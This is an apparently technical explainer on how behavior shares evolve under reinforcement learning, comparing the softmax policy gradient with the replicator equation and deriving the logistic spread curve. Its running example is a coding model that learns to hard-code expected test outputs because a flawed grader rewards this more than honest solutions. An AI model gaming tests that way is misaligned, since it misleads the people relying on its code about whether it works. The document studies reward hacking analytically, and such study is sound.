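# Softmax policy gradient, replicator dynamics and the sigmoid spread of a better-rewarded behavior

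## Behavior shares, rewards and two update rules

In reinforcement learning, a system acts, a scoring procedure rates the result, and an update makes highly rated actions more likely. Companies that build large language models, the programs behind chatbots and coding assistants, use it after first training the model to predict ordinary text. If a model has two ways of earning a score and one earns slightly more, training moves the model toward that one. The share of outputs that use it follows an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid, with a long flat start, a steep middle, and a levelling-off near 100%. A favorable trait spreads through an animal population along a curve of the same shape. The replicator equation, which evolutionary theorists use to describe that spread, matches some learning rules exactly but only resembles the softmax policy gradient, which much language-model training builds on.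 The difference mainly affects how long the flat start lasts.

### Policies and behavior shares

A policy gives a probability to each action a system might take in a given situation. For a language model, the situation is a prompt and the actions are complete texts, so the policy is a probability distribution over every answer the model could return. Each answer it returns is one draw, or sample, from that distribution.

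Nobody can follow the probability of every possible text, so theorists group texts into a few behaviors. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, write the policy as a mixture:

probability of an output = x₁ · (its probability under behavior 1) + x₂ · (its probability under behavior 2) + …

The weights sum to one, and each weight is a behavior share, the probability that a sampled output shows the behavior in question. In one experiment, researchers made the shares easy to measure by fine-tuning Gemma 3 1B, a small open model from Google, to introduce itself as "Alice" in about half its answers and as "Bob" in the rest. They then ran reinforcement learning on questions that only the Alice behavior answered, and Alice's share rose to nearly 1. Accuracy on those questions ended at 63%, against 65.1% for the original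 Gemma, which suggests that training mostly reweighted behaviors the model already had. The mixture formula assumes that the behaviors stay fixed and only the weights change. This is an idealization, because longer training on harder tasks also changes how well a model carries out each behavior.

A neural network produces unrestricted numbers, positive or negative, and something has to turn them into probabilities. The usual device is the softmax function. It gives behavior i the share

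xᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + …)

where the adjustable numbers z are the logits. Only differences between logits matter, since adding 3 to all of them leaves every share as it was. With two behaviors, equal logits give 50% each, a difference of 2.2 gives 90% and 10%, and a difference of 4.6 gives 99% and 1%. No finite logit gives a share of exactly zero. Mertikopoulos and Sandholm (2014), in *Learning in Games via Reinforcement and Regularization*, describe the same function as a compromise: softmax picks the probabilities that maximize the expected score minus a penalty, and the penalty grows as the choice concentrates on one action. One logit per behavior is again a simplification. A real language model computes a logit for every possible next word fragment, and the share of a behavior such as "cheats on the tests" comes out of thousands of those smaller choices.

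### Rewards and an example

*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) breaks the training of a language model into a loop of four steps. The current policy produces a group of outputs for one prompt. A grader gives each output a reward. The algorithm compares each reward with the group's average. An update then raises the probability of the outputs that beat the average and lowers that of the others, and the loop repeats with the new policy.

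*Checking the Checkers* (2026) distinguishes three kinds of automatic grader: programs that compare a final answer with a reference answer, programs that run the output (such as code against unit tests), and language models that act as judges. Any of them can pass a wrong output. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) calls this error a "silent false positive" and links it to reward hacking more directly than the opposite error of rejecting good work. This is because the update depends only on the reward, so it reinforces a wrong output that passes just as it would a right one.

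Suppose a model is learning to program and earns a reward of 1 for each program that passes the unit tests and 0 for each that fails. In 99% of its outputs, it tries to solve the task honestly and passes 80% of the time, for a mean reward of 0.8. In the other 1%, it uses an exploit, a behavior that earns reward without doing the intended task. For example, it might recognize the test inputs and print the expected results without computing them. The exploit always passes, so its mean reward is 1.0 and the reward gap, Δ, is 0.2. The learning rate, which scales every update, is 0.5, so the learning rate times the gap is 0.1 per training step.

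The exploit's share grows from 1% to nearly 100%. The midpoint is the training step at which the share reaches one half, and the rise time is the number of steps it takes to go from 10% to 90%. Neither can be calculated from the rewards alone.

### The advantage and the policy gradient

An output's advantage is its reward minus the average reward for the same prompt. When the exploit makes up 1% of outputs, the average reward is 0.802, so the exploit's mean advantage is +0.198 and the honest behavior's is −0.002. At a share of 50%, the average is 0.9 and the advantages are +0.1 and −0.1. At 90%, they are +0.02 and −0.18. The exploit's advantage shrinks as it spreads because the average reward rises toward the exploit's own reward, but the difference between the two advantages stays at 0.2.

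The policy gradient method raises expected reward by moving the model's parameters in the direction that increases it fastest. The algorithm estimates this direction from samples. For each sampled output, it computes the parameter change that would make that output more likely, then takes a step in that direction proportional to the learning rate and the output's advantage. If the advantage is negative, it steps in the opposite direction.

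With one logit per behavior, the average effect takes two lines to compute. When the policy samples behavior i, which happens with probability xᵢ, the rule moves zᵢ by (1 − xᵢ) times the advantage of i. When it samples some other behavior j, the rule moves zᵢ by −xᵢ times the advantage of j. Advantages average to zero over the whole policy, so most of the terms cancel and leave

average change in zᵢ = learning rate · xᵢ · (rᵢ − r̄)

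where rᵢ is the behavior's mean reward and r̄ the average over all behaviors. This is the softmax policy gradient. Barzdukas and colleagues derive it for their mixtures, and Hennes, Morrill and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Replicator Dynamics*, derive it for games. At the first training step the exploit's logit rises by 0.5 × 0.01 × 0.198, or about 0.001, and the honest behavior's logit falls by the same amount.

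Those figures are expected updates and leave out sampling noise, which is considerable at a 1% share. A group of eight outputs contains no exploit 92% of the time, and such a group provides no comparison between the two behaviors. Barzdukas and colleagues used batches of 32 prompts with eight outputs each in their reinforcement learning. Even a batch of that size contains 2.6 exploits on average, and about one batch in thirteen contains none.

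### The replicator equation

Taylor and Jonker (1978) studied a population of animals that compete with one another, each following one of n fixed strategies. A strategy's payoff in these contests stands for its reproductive success, so strategies that do well leave more descendants. If xᵢ is the fraction of the population that follows strategy i, fᵢ its payoff and f̄ the population's average payoff, then

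dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ (fᵢ − f̄)

Each type's share grows at a rate equal to its payoff minus the average payoff. A strategy that beats the average spreads in proportion to the number of animals that already follow it, so a strategy with no followers stays at zero however good it would be. Rad and colleagues find the same barrier in their model of language-model training. The update can amplify only behaviors that sometimes appear, because a behavior with zero probability never receives a reward. The coding model's exploit can spread only because it starts at 1% rather than zero.

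In biology, payoffs usually depend on the mix of behaviors in the population. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, works through the textbook case of hawks, which fight over food, and doves, which share it. If the food is worth 2 and an injury is worth −4, hawks do better than doves while hawks are rare and worse once they are common, so the population settles at half of each. The coding model's unit tests instead give 0.8 to the honest behavior and 1.0 to the exploit whatever the current mix, so no intermediate share can last, and the exploit's share grows until it has replaced the honest behavior.

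Time is continuous in the equation, while training moves in steps. Taylor and Jonker proved that, outside degenerate cases, a population mix that rare mutants cannot invade is always stable in continuous time, but can be unstable when generations are discrete, because the population overshoots. With fixed rewards the exploit has no balance point to overshoot, and the continuous equation is a fair approximation if the step size is modest.

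Garrido-Merchán translates replicator dynamics into machine learning by treating a type's share of a population and an action's probability under a policy as "the same number in both readings", with mean reward in the role of fitness. Garrido-Merchán also cautions that two models can have the same form but behave differently, and separates correspondences supported by a theorem from mere resemblances. Whether a learning rule follows the replicator equation therefore has to be proved for each rule.

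### Log-odds

Shares are awkward to compare near 0% and 100%. A rise of one percentage point doubles the share of a behavior that starts at 1% but hardly changes the share of one that starts at 50%. The odds of a behavior are its share, x, divided by the share of everything else, 1−x. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, L = ln(x/(1−x)).

| Exploit share | Odds | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
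| 1% | 1 to 99 | −4.60 |
| 10% | 1 to 9 | −2.20 |
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 0 |
| 90% | 9 to 1 | +2.20 |

Raising the share of exploits from 1% to 10% takes 2.4 units on the log-odds scale, slightly more than the 2.2 units from 10% to 50%, even though the first rise covers only 9 percentage points and the second covers 40. Much of the distance to a takeover therefore lies in the range where a casual observer would see almost no exploits. For a softmax policy with two behaviors, the log-odds L equal the difference between the two logits, so an update to the logits changes L by the change in that difference.

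Under the replicator equation, the log-odds L change at a constant speed. The exploit's share grows at the proportional rate f₁ − f̄ and the honest share at f₂ − f̄, so L changes at the difference between these rates, f₁ − f₂, which is the payoff gap. For the coding model, with the learning rate included, L rises by 0.1 at every step whether the exploit is rare or common. This constant speed is the selection rate, s, and it makes the exploit's share follow a logistic curve.

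### Two rules, one example

The rules differ in how they move the logits. A learner that adds each behavior's full payoff to its logit, rare or common, changes zᵢ by

learning rate · rᵢ

and Mertikopoulos and Sandholm show that, in continuous time, shares under this kind of accumulation follow the replicator equation. The softmax policy gradient changes zᵢ by

learning rate · xᵢ · (rᵢ − r̄)

Subtracting the average shifts all logits equally, so it doesn't change the behavior shares. The rules differ because the policy gradient has an extra factor of xᵢ. Hennes and colleagues attribute the policy gradient's slowness in raising the probability of a currently unlikely action to this factor. Barzdukas and colleagues remark that the policy-gradient equation "closely resembles, but does not quite recover" the replicator equation. The resemblance can mislead. Garrido-Merchán's table of learning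 dynamics lists softmax policy gradient as the reinforcement-learning counterpart of multiplicative weights, but multiplicative weights adds full payoffs to the logits and so lacks the factor xᵢ.

At the first training step, full payoffs raise the coding model's log-odds of the exploit by 0.1, which lifts the exploit from 1% to about 1.10% of outputs. The policy gradient raises them by about 0.002, a fiftieth as much, which lifts the exploit to about 1.002%. Rad and colleagues describe two behaviors with a single logit instead of one each, which halves the policy gradient's speed further without changing the shape of its curve. Training methods for language models make other changes. GRPO, for example, also divides each advantage by the spread of rewards within its group.

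Barzdukas and colleagues prove that, under the softmax policy gradient with fixed behaviors and exact expected updates, every behavior with less than the highest mean reward eventually loses its whole share. So the exploit eventually takes over under this rule too, though the proof does not establish how long that takes. The proof also applies to a policy with one free logit per behavior. A neural network shares its parameters among all behaviors, so only an experiment can show whether it follows the formula.

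Rad and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-3B, an open model with about three billion parameters, on Python tasks with deliberately corrupted rewards. They summarize a grader by Youden's index, the rate at which it passes good outputs minus the rate at which it passes bad ones. Accuracy on held-out tasks rose in the runs with a positive index and fell in those with a negative one, as their equation predicts. If honest attempts count as good and exploits as bad, the coding model's tests have an index of 0.8 − 1.0 = −0.2, and a negative index means the bad behavior takes over. But this kind of experiment checks only the direction of change, which is the same under the replicator equation and the policy gradient. To tell their curves apart, an experiment must log the exploit's share step by step, from a small starting value, in a run where the reward gap is known.

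Simulations can test, with little compute, how well the expected update holds up under finite steps, sampling noise and extra behaviors, but their results apply only to the artificial policy being simulated. Large training runs use the real models, but the models get better at solving tasks honestly during the run, which narrows the reward gap, and an exploit may work on only some prompts. As a result, several different sigmoids can fit the same few measurements.

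## Learning rules proved to follow the replicator equation

### Cross learning

The oldest of these rules comes from psychology. In a 1951 article and in the book *Stochastic Models for Learning* (1955), R. R. Bush and F. Mosteller described a learner as a set of response probabilities that shift a little after every trial. Such a learner repeats actions that led to satisfactory outcomes and avoids those that did not. Izquierdo, Izquierdo and colleagues call this pattern one of the most widespread adaptation mechanisms in nature in *Transient and asymptotic dynamics of reinforcement learning in games* (2007). The economist J. G. Cross applied the idea to economic behavior in 1973, and his version is now called Cross learning.

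Cross learning has no logits. It stores the behavior shares themselves and moves them after each sampled action. Zhang, Stella and Barreiro Gomez (2025), in *Experience-replay Innovative Dynamics*, write out the update. With step size α (another name for the learning rate) and r for the payoff just received:

if the policy took action i, xᵢ rises by α · r · (1 − xᵢ)

if it took any other action, xᵢ falls by α · r · xᵢ

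After each action, Cross learning moves that action's probability a fraction α · r of the way to 1 and reduces every other action's probability by the same fraction, so the probabilities still sum to 1. This fraction must lie between 0 and 1. A negative payoff could push a rare action's probability below zero, so Cross learning needs payoffs that are never negative, such as the coding model's 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail.

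Every positive payoff strengthens the action that earned it, even a mediocre one. A better action gains ground only because its payoffs are larger or more frequent. To find the average effect, weight each case by how often it happens. Action i comes up with probability xᵢ and each other action j with probability xⱼ:

average change in xᵢ = xᵢ · α rᵢ (1 − xᵢ) − Σⱼ≠ᵢ xⱼ · α rⱼ xᵢ

Both terms contain α and xᵢ, which come out as a common factor:

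= α xᵢ · [rᵢ − xᵢ rᵢ − Σⱼ≠ᵢ xⱼ rⱼ]

The two subtracted terms add up to the average reward over all actions, r̄:

= α xᵢ (rᵢ − r̄)

This is the right-hand side of the replicator equation times the step size. The derivation also holds for random payoffs, with rᵢ as the mean, because the update is proportional to the payoff. Zhang and colleagues work with other evolutionary equations that apply a nonlinear function to payoffs. In those equations a single noisy payoff can't replace the mean, so their algorithm has to average stored past rewards.

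### The theorem of Börgers and Sarin

A learning rule can match the replicator equation on average while individual runs follow different paths. In the coding example, after one Cross update with α = 0.5 on one sampled output, the exploit's share is 50.5% with probability 1%, 0.5% with probability 79.2%, and still 1% with probability 19.8%. The average change is a rise of 0.099 percentage points, exactly what the replicator equation gives, but none of the three outcomes is a rise of that size.

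Börgers and Sarin (1997), in *Learning Through Reinforcement and Replicator Dynamics*, proved that the paths also agree as the steps become small. In their setting, the players of a game learn by a version of Bush and Mosteller's rule. A single learner with fixed mean rewards is the special case in which the opponent has only one move. The rule starts from a fixed policy and runs for T/α steps, where α is the step size and T is a fixed length of time. As α goes to zero, the probability that the learner's shares stay within any chosen distance of the replicator path up to time T goes to one.

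Smaller steps suppress the noise. Each step moves the shares by an amount of order α, so its variance is of order α². Over T/α steps, the total drift is of order T, while the total variance is of order αT, which goes to zero as α does.

The rarer a behavior is at the start, the smaller the step size α must be for learning to follow the replicator equation closely. In the coding example with α = 0.001, one unit of rescaled time is 1,000 sampled outputs. Under the replicator equation, the exploit's share rises from 1% to about 1.2% over that unit, but the random spread (one standard deviation) is about 0.3 percentage points, larger than the rise. With α = 0.00001, the spread shrinks to 0.03 points and the path recognizably follows the equation. A behavior that starts at 0.01% would need a step size smaller by roughly another factor of 100.

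### Why the theorem stops at finite times

Börgers and Sarin fix T before they let α shrink. The order matters because a learner with a fixed step size, however small, eventually departs from the replicator path. Each positive payoff changes the action probabilities, so the random motion dies down only where one action has all the probability. The process therefore ends at a single action, which need not be the best one.

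Under the replicator equation, the exploit always takes over the whole population, but the coding model can lose it by chance. At α = 0.01, every honest program that passes shrinks the exploit's share by 1% of its value. If the policy never samples the exploit, the share decays so fast that the probabilities of sampling it sum to only 0.01 / (0.01 × 0.8) = 1.25 over an infinite run. The chance of drawing no exploits is therefore about e^−1.25, or 29%. Some other runs draw a few exploits and still lose the behavior. A branching-process calculation, which population geneticists use to find the chance that a new mutation survives, puts the total chance of losing the exploit at roughly 63%. At α = 0.001, that total falls to about 1%.

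In games, the discrepancy can be even larger. Bauer, West and colleagues (2026), in *Mutation-bias learning*, point out that Cross learning cannot learn an equilibrium that mixes several actions, and that in rock-paper-scissors it quickly drifts off the path of the replicator equation, which circles the equilibrium without reaching it. *Fixation and escape times in stochastic game learning* (2011) studies a related effect in a different learning rule. A finite population can lose all but one type by chance even when the replicator equation would keep it at a mixture, and similarly, a player who is learning can end up choosing only one action.

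To keep chance alone from permanently eliminating an action, Bauer and colleagues add a small constant pull toward a fixed mix of actions, the learning counterpart of mutation. The pull keeps every action's probability above zero. They prove that the modified rule repeatedly returns to any neighborhood of a stable mixed equilibrium, even with steps of finite size. However, the pull slightly shifts the resting point.

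Ianni's *Learning Strict Nash Equilibrium Through Reinforcement* shows that the replicator approximation can hold even over an infinite time near a strict equilibrium, a state in which any player who changes action does strictly worse. A policy that consists almost entirely of exploits is similar, since switching to the honest behavior lowers mean reward by 0.2. For the coding model, random variation is therefore mostly a risk to the approximation at the beginning, while the exploit is rare.

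### Failures that count as punishments

Cross learning does not change the policy after a payoff of zero. Other versions of the Bush–Mosteller model treat a failure as a punishment, which lowers the probability of the action just taken and raises the probabilities of the others. In the working-paper version of their article, Börgers and Sarin give conditions under which the limit of the learning model is the replicator equation. When the conditions fail, they find that the replicator process still plays an important part in the limit, but that probability matching also affects it.

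Probability matching means choosing an action about as often as that action is the best choice. *Probability matching and reinforcement learning* describes it as a suboptimal habit that psychologists and experimental economists have repeatedly reported, and shows that learning by reinforcement can produce it. For example, suppose exactly one of two buttons is correct on each trial, the left one 70% of the time, and the learner treats a failure on one button as a success for the other. The probability x of pressing left then rises by α(1 − x) when left was correct and falls by αx when right was correct, whichever button the learner pressed. The average change is α(0.7 − x), so the learner settles around 70% left. It is then correct on 58% of trials, compared with 70% for someone who always presses left.

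Punishment also changes the start of the curve. Apply the same rule to the coding model, with a failed test as a punishment of the same strength as a reward. The average change in the exploit's share x becomes

α · [x(1 − x) − 0.8 x(1 − x) + 0.2 (1 − x)²] = 0.2 α (1 − x)

The factor x, which makes a rare behavior spread slowly, has canceled. Failed honest attempts now push probability toward the exploit even when the policy never samples the exploit. The exploit's share grows fastest at the start and reaches one half after about 3.4 units of rescaled time, compared with 23 under the replicator equation. Whether the exploit's spread is S-shaped therefore depends on how the learning rule handles failures as well as on the reward gap.

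### Multiplicative weights

Multiplicative weights needs no limit of small steps. With step size η, each behavior's share changes to

new xᵢ = xᵢ · exp(η rᵢ) / (sum of xⱼ · exp(η rⱼ) over all behaviors)

The denominator is the same for every behavior, so it drops out of the ratio between any two of them:

new x₁ / new x₂ = (x₁ / x₂) · exp(η (r₁ − r₂))

Taking logarithms shows that the log-odds of behavior 1 against behavior 2 rise by exactly η (r₁ − r₂) at every step. In the coding model, this increase is 0.1, the selection rate. With a step size ten times larger, the log-odds rise by 1 per step, and the shares match every tenth point of the original sequence, so they still lie on the replicator curve.

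Even with the noise averaged away, Cross learning doesn't raise the exploit's log-odds by the same amount at every share. Averaged over a very large batch, the Cross update would multiply each share by 1 + α(rᵢ − r̄). With α = 0.5, the exploit's log-odds would then rise by 0.095 at a share of 1%, 0.100 at 50% and 0.105 at 99%. The differences vanish as α approaches zero, and multiplicative weights doesn't have them at any step size.

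In biology, when generations don't overlap, a type's share in the next generation is its current share times its fitness divided by the average fitness. If fitness is the exponential of payoff, this is multiplicative weights. Hennes and colleagues note that the rule is also called Hedge, exponential weights and entropic mirror descent. *On the robustness of learning in games with stochastically perturbed payoff observations* (2014) credits Rustichini (1999) with an early account of the rule's link with evolution.

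Each step adds η times the current reward gap to the log-odds. After any number of steps, the log-odds therefore equal their starting value plus η times the sum of the gaps so far, regardless of the order in which the gaps occurred. If the honest behavior leads by 0.1 for 100 steps and the exploit then leads by 0.2 for 50, the exploit's share returns to its starting value. Order doesn't matter in the replicator equation with a changing gap either.

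Noise in the payoffs does less harm here than in Cross learning. If the learner sees every behavior's payoff with some random error, the errors add up like a random walk, growing with the square root of the number of steps, while the sum of the true gaps grows in proportion to the number of steps and eventually exceeds them. *On the robustness of learning in games* contains a general version of this result for continuous time, in which dominated strategies, those that always have a lower payoff than some alternative, die out however large the errors are.

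The match with the replicator equation is exact under two conditions. The first is that the mean rewards must not depend on the policy's own shares. The coding model meets this condition because its mean rewards are fixed. In a game, the opponents adapt to the policy, so the payoffs change between steps, while the replicator equation follows them continuously. *On the discrete-time origins of the replicator dynamics* (2024) examines several discrete models whose limit is the replicator equation, and finds that in games large steps can turn convergence into instability and chaos.

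Second, the learner must know the payoff of every behavior at each step, including those it did not try. Hennes and colleagues call this the all-actions setting. A company training a language model sees rewards only for the outputs it samples.

### The natural policy gradient

The direction in which expected reward rises fastest depends on how distance is measured. The ordinary softmax policy gradient uses the distance between logits, which poorly reflects how much the policy changes. Increasing the difference between two logits by 0.1 raises a share of 50% to 52.5%, but a share of 1% to only about 1.1%.

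Kakade proposed the natural policy gradient in 2002. It measures distance by the change in the probabilities, for which the tool is the Fisher information matrix F. For a softmax with one logit per behavior, its entry for behaviors i and j is xᵢ(1 − xᵢ) when i and j are the same and −xᵢxⱼ when they differ. Multiply F by the list of mean rewards, and the entry for behavior i is

xᵢ(1 − xᵢ) rᵢ − Σⱼ≠ᵢ xᵢ xⱼ rⱼ = xᵢ (rᵢ − r̄)

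This is exactly the softmax policy gradient. In other words, the ordinary gradient is F times the rewards. The natural gradient undoes the multiplication by F and leaves the rewards themselves, so each logit changes by

learning rate · (rᵢ − r̄)

and the shares change as under multiplicative weights. One technical point needs care. Each row of F sums to zero, so F has no ordinary inverse, and the result is fixed only up to a constant added to every logit, which leaves the policy unchanged.

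At the first step of the coding example, the ordinary gradient is +0.00198 for the exploit's logit and −0.00198 for the honest one. The relevant entry of F is 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099. Dividing 0.00198 by 0.0099 gives 0.2, which is the difference between the two logits' updates before the learning rate is applied and equals the reward gap. With a learning rate of 0.5, the log-odds rise by 0.1.

### A reward step with a KL penalty

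The same rule follows from an optimization problem without any gradients. Suppose that at each step the trainer picks the new policy p that maximizes expected reward minus a charge for moving away from the current policy x:

Σ pᵢ rᵢ − (1/η) · KL(p‖x), where KL(p‖x) = Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / xᵢ)

The KL divergence is zero when the two policies agree and grows as they separate. At the maximum, moving a little probability from one behavior to another brings no gain, so rᵢ − (1/η) ln(pᵢ / xᵢ) must be equal for all behaviors. Solving for pᵢ gives pᵢ proportional to xᵢ · exp(η rᵢ), which is multiplicative weights again, at any step size. Because the penalty is always measured from the current policy, it never holds the policy near its starting point as training proceeds.

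The two-behavior case shows why the speed is constant. Shifting the log-odds by a small amount δ raises expected reward by about x(1 − x) · Δ · δ and incurs a KL penalty of about x(1 − x) · δ² / (2η). The factor x(1 − x) cancels, so the best shift is δ = ηΔ for any share x. The ordinary gradient step instead corresponds to a penalty on the squared change in the logits. That penalty has no x(1 − x) factor, so the best shift is 2η · x(1 − x) · Δ, which is tiny when the behavior is rare.

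The direction of the KL divergence matters when steps are finite. If the trainer penalizes KL(x‖p), where x is the current policy, the exploit's log-odds rise by 0.105 when its share is 1% and by 0.095 when its share is 99%. This variant follows the replicator equation only in the limit of small steps.

### Neural Replicator Dynamics

All the exact matches so far assume one freely adjustable number per behavior. Hennes and colleagues wanted a version that works with a neural network, and called it Neural Replicator Dynamics, or NeuRD. They start from the replicator equation in logit form, in which each logit rises at a rate equal to its behavior's advantage. One finite step of that equation gives a target for every logit. The algorithm then adjusts the network's parameters to bring its logits closer to those targets, measured by squared distance. The two updates differ in one place:

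policy gradient: parameter change = η · Σ (gradient of the probability xᵢ) · (rᵢ − r̄)

NeuRD: parameter change = η · Σ (gradient of the logit zᵢ) · (rᵢ − r̄)

Softmax policy gradient differentiates through the softmax, whose slope is close to zero for a rare behavior. NeuRD skips this step, which removes the factor xᵢ from the update. Hennes and colleagues describe the change as a one-line fix. They prove that with one logit per behavior NeuRD is identical to multiplicative weights, and that in general it applies the natural gradient at the softmax and the ordinary gradient in the rest of the network. Using the natural gradient for the whole network would require inverting a Fisher matrix over all its parameters, which takes a lot of computation for a large model.

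They also derive the ordinary policy gradient from the replicator equation, but deriving a rule from that equation does not guarantee that the rule follows its curve. The derivation sets a target in probabilities instead of logits, and the algorithm takes one gradient step toward it on a KL-type measure. In the coding example, the first step covers only about a fiftieth of the distance to the target.

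A network brings a complication of its own. A parameter change that raises one behavior's logit usually moves the others too. Let k₁₁ and k₂₂ measure how strongly the exploit's and the honest behavior's logits respond to changes made on their own account, and k₁₂ how strongly each responds to changes made for the other. For small steps, NeuRD then raises the exploit's log-odds by

ηΔ · [(1 − x)(k₁₁ − k₁₂) + x(k₂₂ − k₁₂)]

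If both behaviors respond equally, the bracket is constant, and the exploit still spreads along a replicator curve with a rescaled selection rate. If they don't, the selection rate changes steadily as the exploit spreads. The k's may also change during training, and probably do in a large model.

Hennes and colleagues first tested NeuRD in a biased form of rock-paper-scissors with one logit per action, where it approached equilibrium faster than the policy gradient, which stopped improving early. They then trained small networks (two layers, 128 hidden units) on Kuhn poker, Leduc poker and the bidding game Goofspiel, with 40 random initializations each and rewards that changed sign during training. NeuRD converged faster in all three and ended closer to equilibrium. The experiments measured how much a player could gain by switching to the best response. The results support NeuRD as an algorithm,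 but they don't establish that a network trained with it follows a replicator curve, because Hennes and colleagues didn't plot any single behavior's share against a known reward gap.

### The cost of learning from samples

Exact NeuRD adds up the advantages of all behaviors. With samples, the trainer learns about the exploit's reward only when the policy produces an exploit, which happens a fraction x of the time, so the algorithm has to divide the sampled advantage by x to make the average update correct. Hennes and colleagues mention this division by the probability as a standard part of sampled updates. In the ordinary policy gradient, the resulting factor of 1/xᵢ cancels against the xᵢ in the gradient of the probability, but in NeuRD it remains.

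In the coding model, when the exploit has a 1% share, sampling it once raises its logit by 0.5 × 0.198 / 0.01 = 9.9. Its log-odds jump from −4.6 to +5.3, which takes it from 1% to 99.5% of outputs. The other 99% of samples barely move its logit. The average rise is the correct 0.1, with a standard deviation of about 1.0. With the ordinary policy gradient, the log-odds rise by about 0.002 on average, with a standard deviation of about 0.02.

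With two behaviors, a sampled NeuRD step is exactly the sampled policy-gradient step divided by 2x(1 − x). The division scales the average step and the noise equally, by about 50 at a 1% share, so both rules have the same ratio of noise to signal. NeuRD's jumps are larger in absolute size, though, and a jump of 9.9 in the log-odds can complete or undo a takeover, while a jump of 0.2 is harmless. Averaging over 256 outputs cuts NeuRD's standard deviation to about 0.06 per step, below the average rise of 0.1. A smaller learning rate also helps but requires more steps.

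No sampled rule that follows the replicator equation can avoid this. Under the equation, the log-odds must rise in proportion to the exploit's mean reward, equally fast at every share. Only sampled exploits provide information about that reward, so each one must count for more as exploits become rarer, in proportion to 1/x. Cross learning also weights rare exploits more heavily, since one sampled exploit raises a small share x by nearly α, which multiplies the odds by about 1 + α/x. That is why its step size has to be small compared with the starting share, and why one update at α = 0.5 took the share from 1% to 50.5%.

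### The rules compared

In the table, mean rewards are fixed, α and η are step sizes, and "exact" means the log-odds rise by the step size times the reward gap at every step.

| Rule | Update | Continuous-time limit | Match with the replicator equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross learning, one sample at a time | xᵢ rises by α r (1 − xᵢ) if sampled, otherwise falls by α r xᵢ | Replicator equation | Average change matches at every step; the path matches only for small α over a fixed time |
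| Cross learning, noise averaged away | xᵢ · [1 + α(rᵢ − r̄)] | Replicator equation | Approximate at finite steps |
| Bush–Mosteller rule with punishments | As Cross learning, but a failure moves probability to the other actions | Replicator term plus a second term | No match |
| Multiplicative weights (Hedge) | xᵢ · exp(η rᵢ), then rescale | Replicator equation | Exact at any step size |
| Natural policy gradient, one logit per behavior | zᵢ rises by η(rᵢ − r̄) | Replicator equation | Exact; same rule as multiplicative weights |
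| Reward step with penalty KL(new‖current)/η | Maximize expected reward minus the penalty | Replicator equation | Exact; same rule as multiplicative weights |
| NeuRD, one logit per behavior, all rewards known | zᵢ rises by η(rᵢ − r̄) | Replicator equation | Exact; same rule as multiplicative weights |
| NeuRD, neural network | Parameters move by η · Σ (gradient of zᵢ)(rᵢ − r̄) | Replicator equation with a speed that can vary | Exact up to a constant factor only for small steps and equal, unchanging responses |
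| Softmax policy gradient | zᵢ rises by η xᵢ (rᵢ − r̄) | A different equation, with an extra factor of xᵢ | No match |

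## The logistic curve: what sets its midpoint and slope

Multiplicative weights, the natural policy gradient and the other rules that match the replicator equation all produce the same logistic curve when two behaviors compete and the reward gap between them stays constant. The formulas for that curve follow algebraically from the equation, so a training run will depart from them wherever its learning rule departs from the equation.

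### Deriving the curve

With two behaviors, the average reward is x · r₁ + (1 − x) · r₂, where x is the exploit's share. The exploit's advantage is therefore (1 − x) · Δ. With that in the replicator equation, and the learning rate included in the selection rate s, the exploit's share grows at the speed

dx/dt = s · x(1 − x)

Because the log-odds rise at the constant speed s, they follow a straight line from their starting value L₀ = ln(x₀/(1 − x₀)):

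L(t) = L₀ + s · t

To get back to shares, take the exponential of both sides and solve for x:

x(t) = 1 / (1 + ((1 − x₀)/x₀) · exp(−s · t))

This logistic curve depends only on the starting share and the selection rate. The learning rate and the reward gap affect the curve only through their product, so nobody can tell from the curve alone whether a fast takeover came from a large reward gap or a large learning rate.

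In the coding model, x₀ is 1% and s is 0.1 per step. The exploit's share is 2.7% after 10 steps, 7% after 20, 17% after 30, 36% after 40, 60% after 50 and 80% after 60.

### Midpoint, steepest slope and rise time

The share reaches one half when the log-odds reach zero. They start at L₀, which is negative for a rare behavior, and climb by s per step, so

midpoint = ln((1 − x₀)/x₀) / s

For the coding model this is ln 99 / 0.1 = 4.6 / 0.1, or about 46 steps.

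The slope of the curve is s · x(1 − x). The product x(1 − x) is largest at x = ½, where it equals ¼, so

steepest slope = s / 4

or 2.5 percentage points per step in the example. The same product is the variance of a yes-or-no outcome that happens with probability x. A behavior spreads fastest when a group of outputs is most evenly divided over it, because only a divided group lets the update compare the two. Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) describes this in training runs. The company gave Llama 3.2 1B, a small open model from Meta, a hidden bonus for using a word such as "silver", and the variance of the bonus within a group peaked within two steps of the word's takeoff, when its share was between 34% and 58%. For an all-or-nothing bonus, though, a peak near one half is arithmetic and would appear under any learning rule.

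The log-odds are −ln 9 at a share of 10% and +ln 9 at 90%. Crossing that distance at speed s takes

rise time = 2 ln 9 / s ≈ 4.39 / s

which is about 44 steps for the coding model. The starting share has dropped out. A behavior that begins at one in a million takes exactly as long to go from 10% to 90% as one that begins at 5%. The choice of 10% and 90% is a convention, and the time from 5% to 95% is 5.9 / s.

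Epidemiologists fit this curve to virus variants, which compete for hosts much as behaviors compete for probability. In *Observation delays can bias inference of selective advantage in evolutionary competition*, Valaška and Boďová (2026) fitted a straight line to the log-odds of each new coronavirus variant among sequenced samples in the United Kingdom. Delta's log-odds against Alpha rose by 0.107 per day and Omicron's against Delta by 0.237 per day. By the formula, the rise times are 41 and 19 days. The coding model's exploit spreads almost exactly as fast per training step as Delta did per day.

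### The starting share counts only through its logarithm

If the exploit starts at 0.1% instead of 1%, the midpoint moves to ln 999 / 0.1, or about 69 steps, and the curve keeps its shape. Starting ten times rarer delays the midpoint by about 23 steps because the log-odds must rise about 2.3 more to reach zero. Changing the reward gap or the learning rate stretches or compresses the entire curve.

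| Starting share | Selection rate per step | Midpoint (steps) | Steepest slope (points per step) | Rise time (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1 | 46 | 2.5 | 44 |
| 0.1% | 0.1 | 69 | 2.5 | 44 |
| One in a million | 0.1 | 138 | 2.5 | 44 |
| 1% | 0.05 | 92 | 1.25 | 88 |
| 1% | 0.2 | 23 | 5 | 22 |

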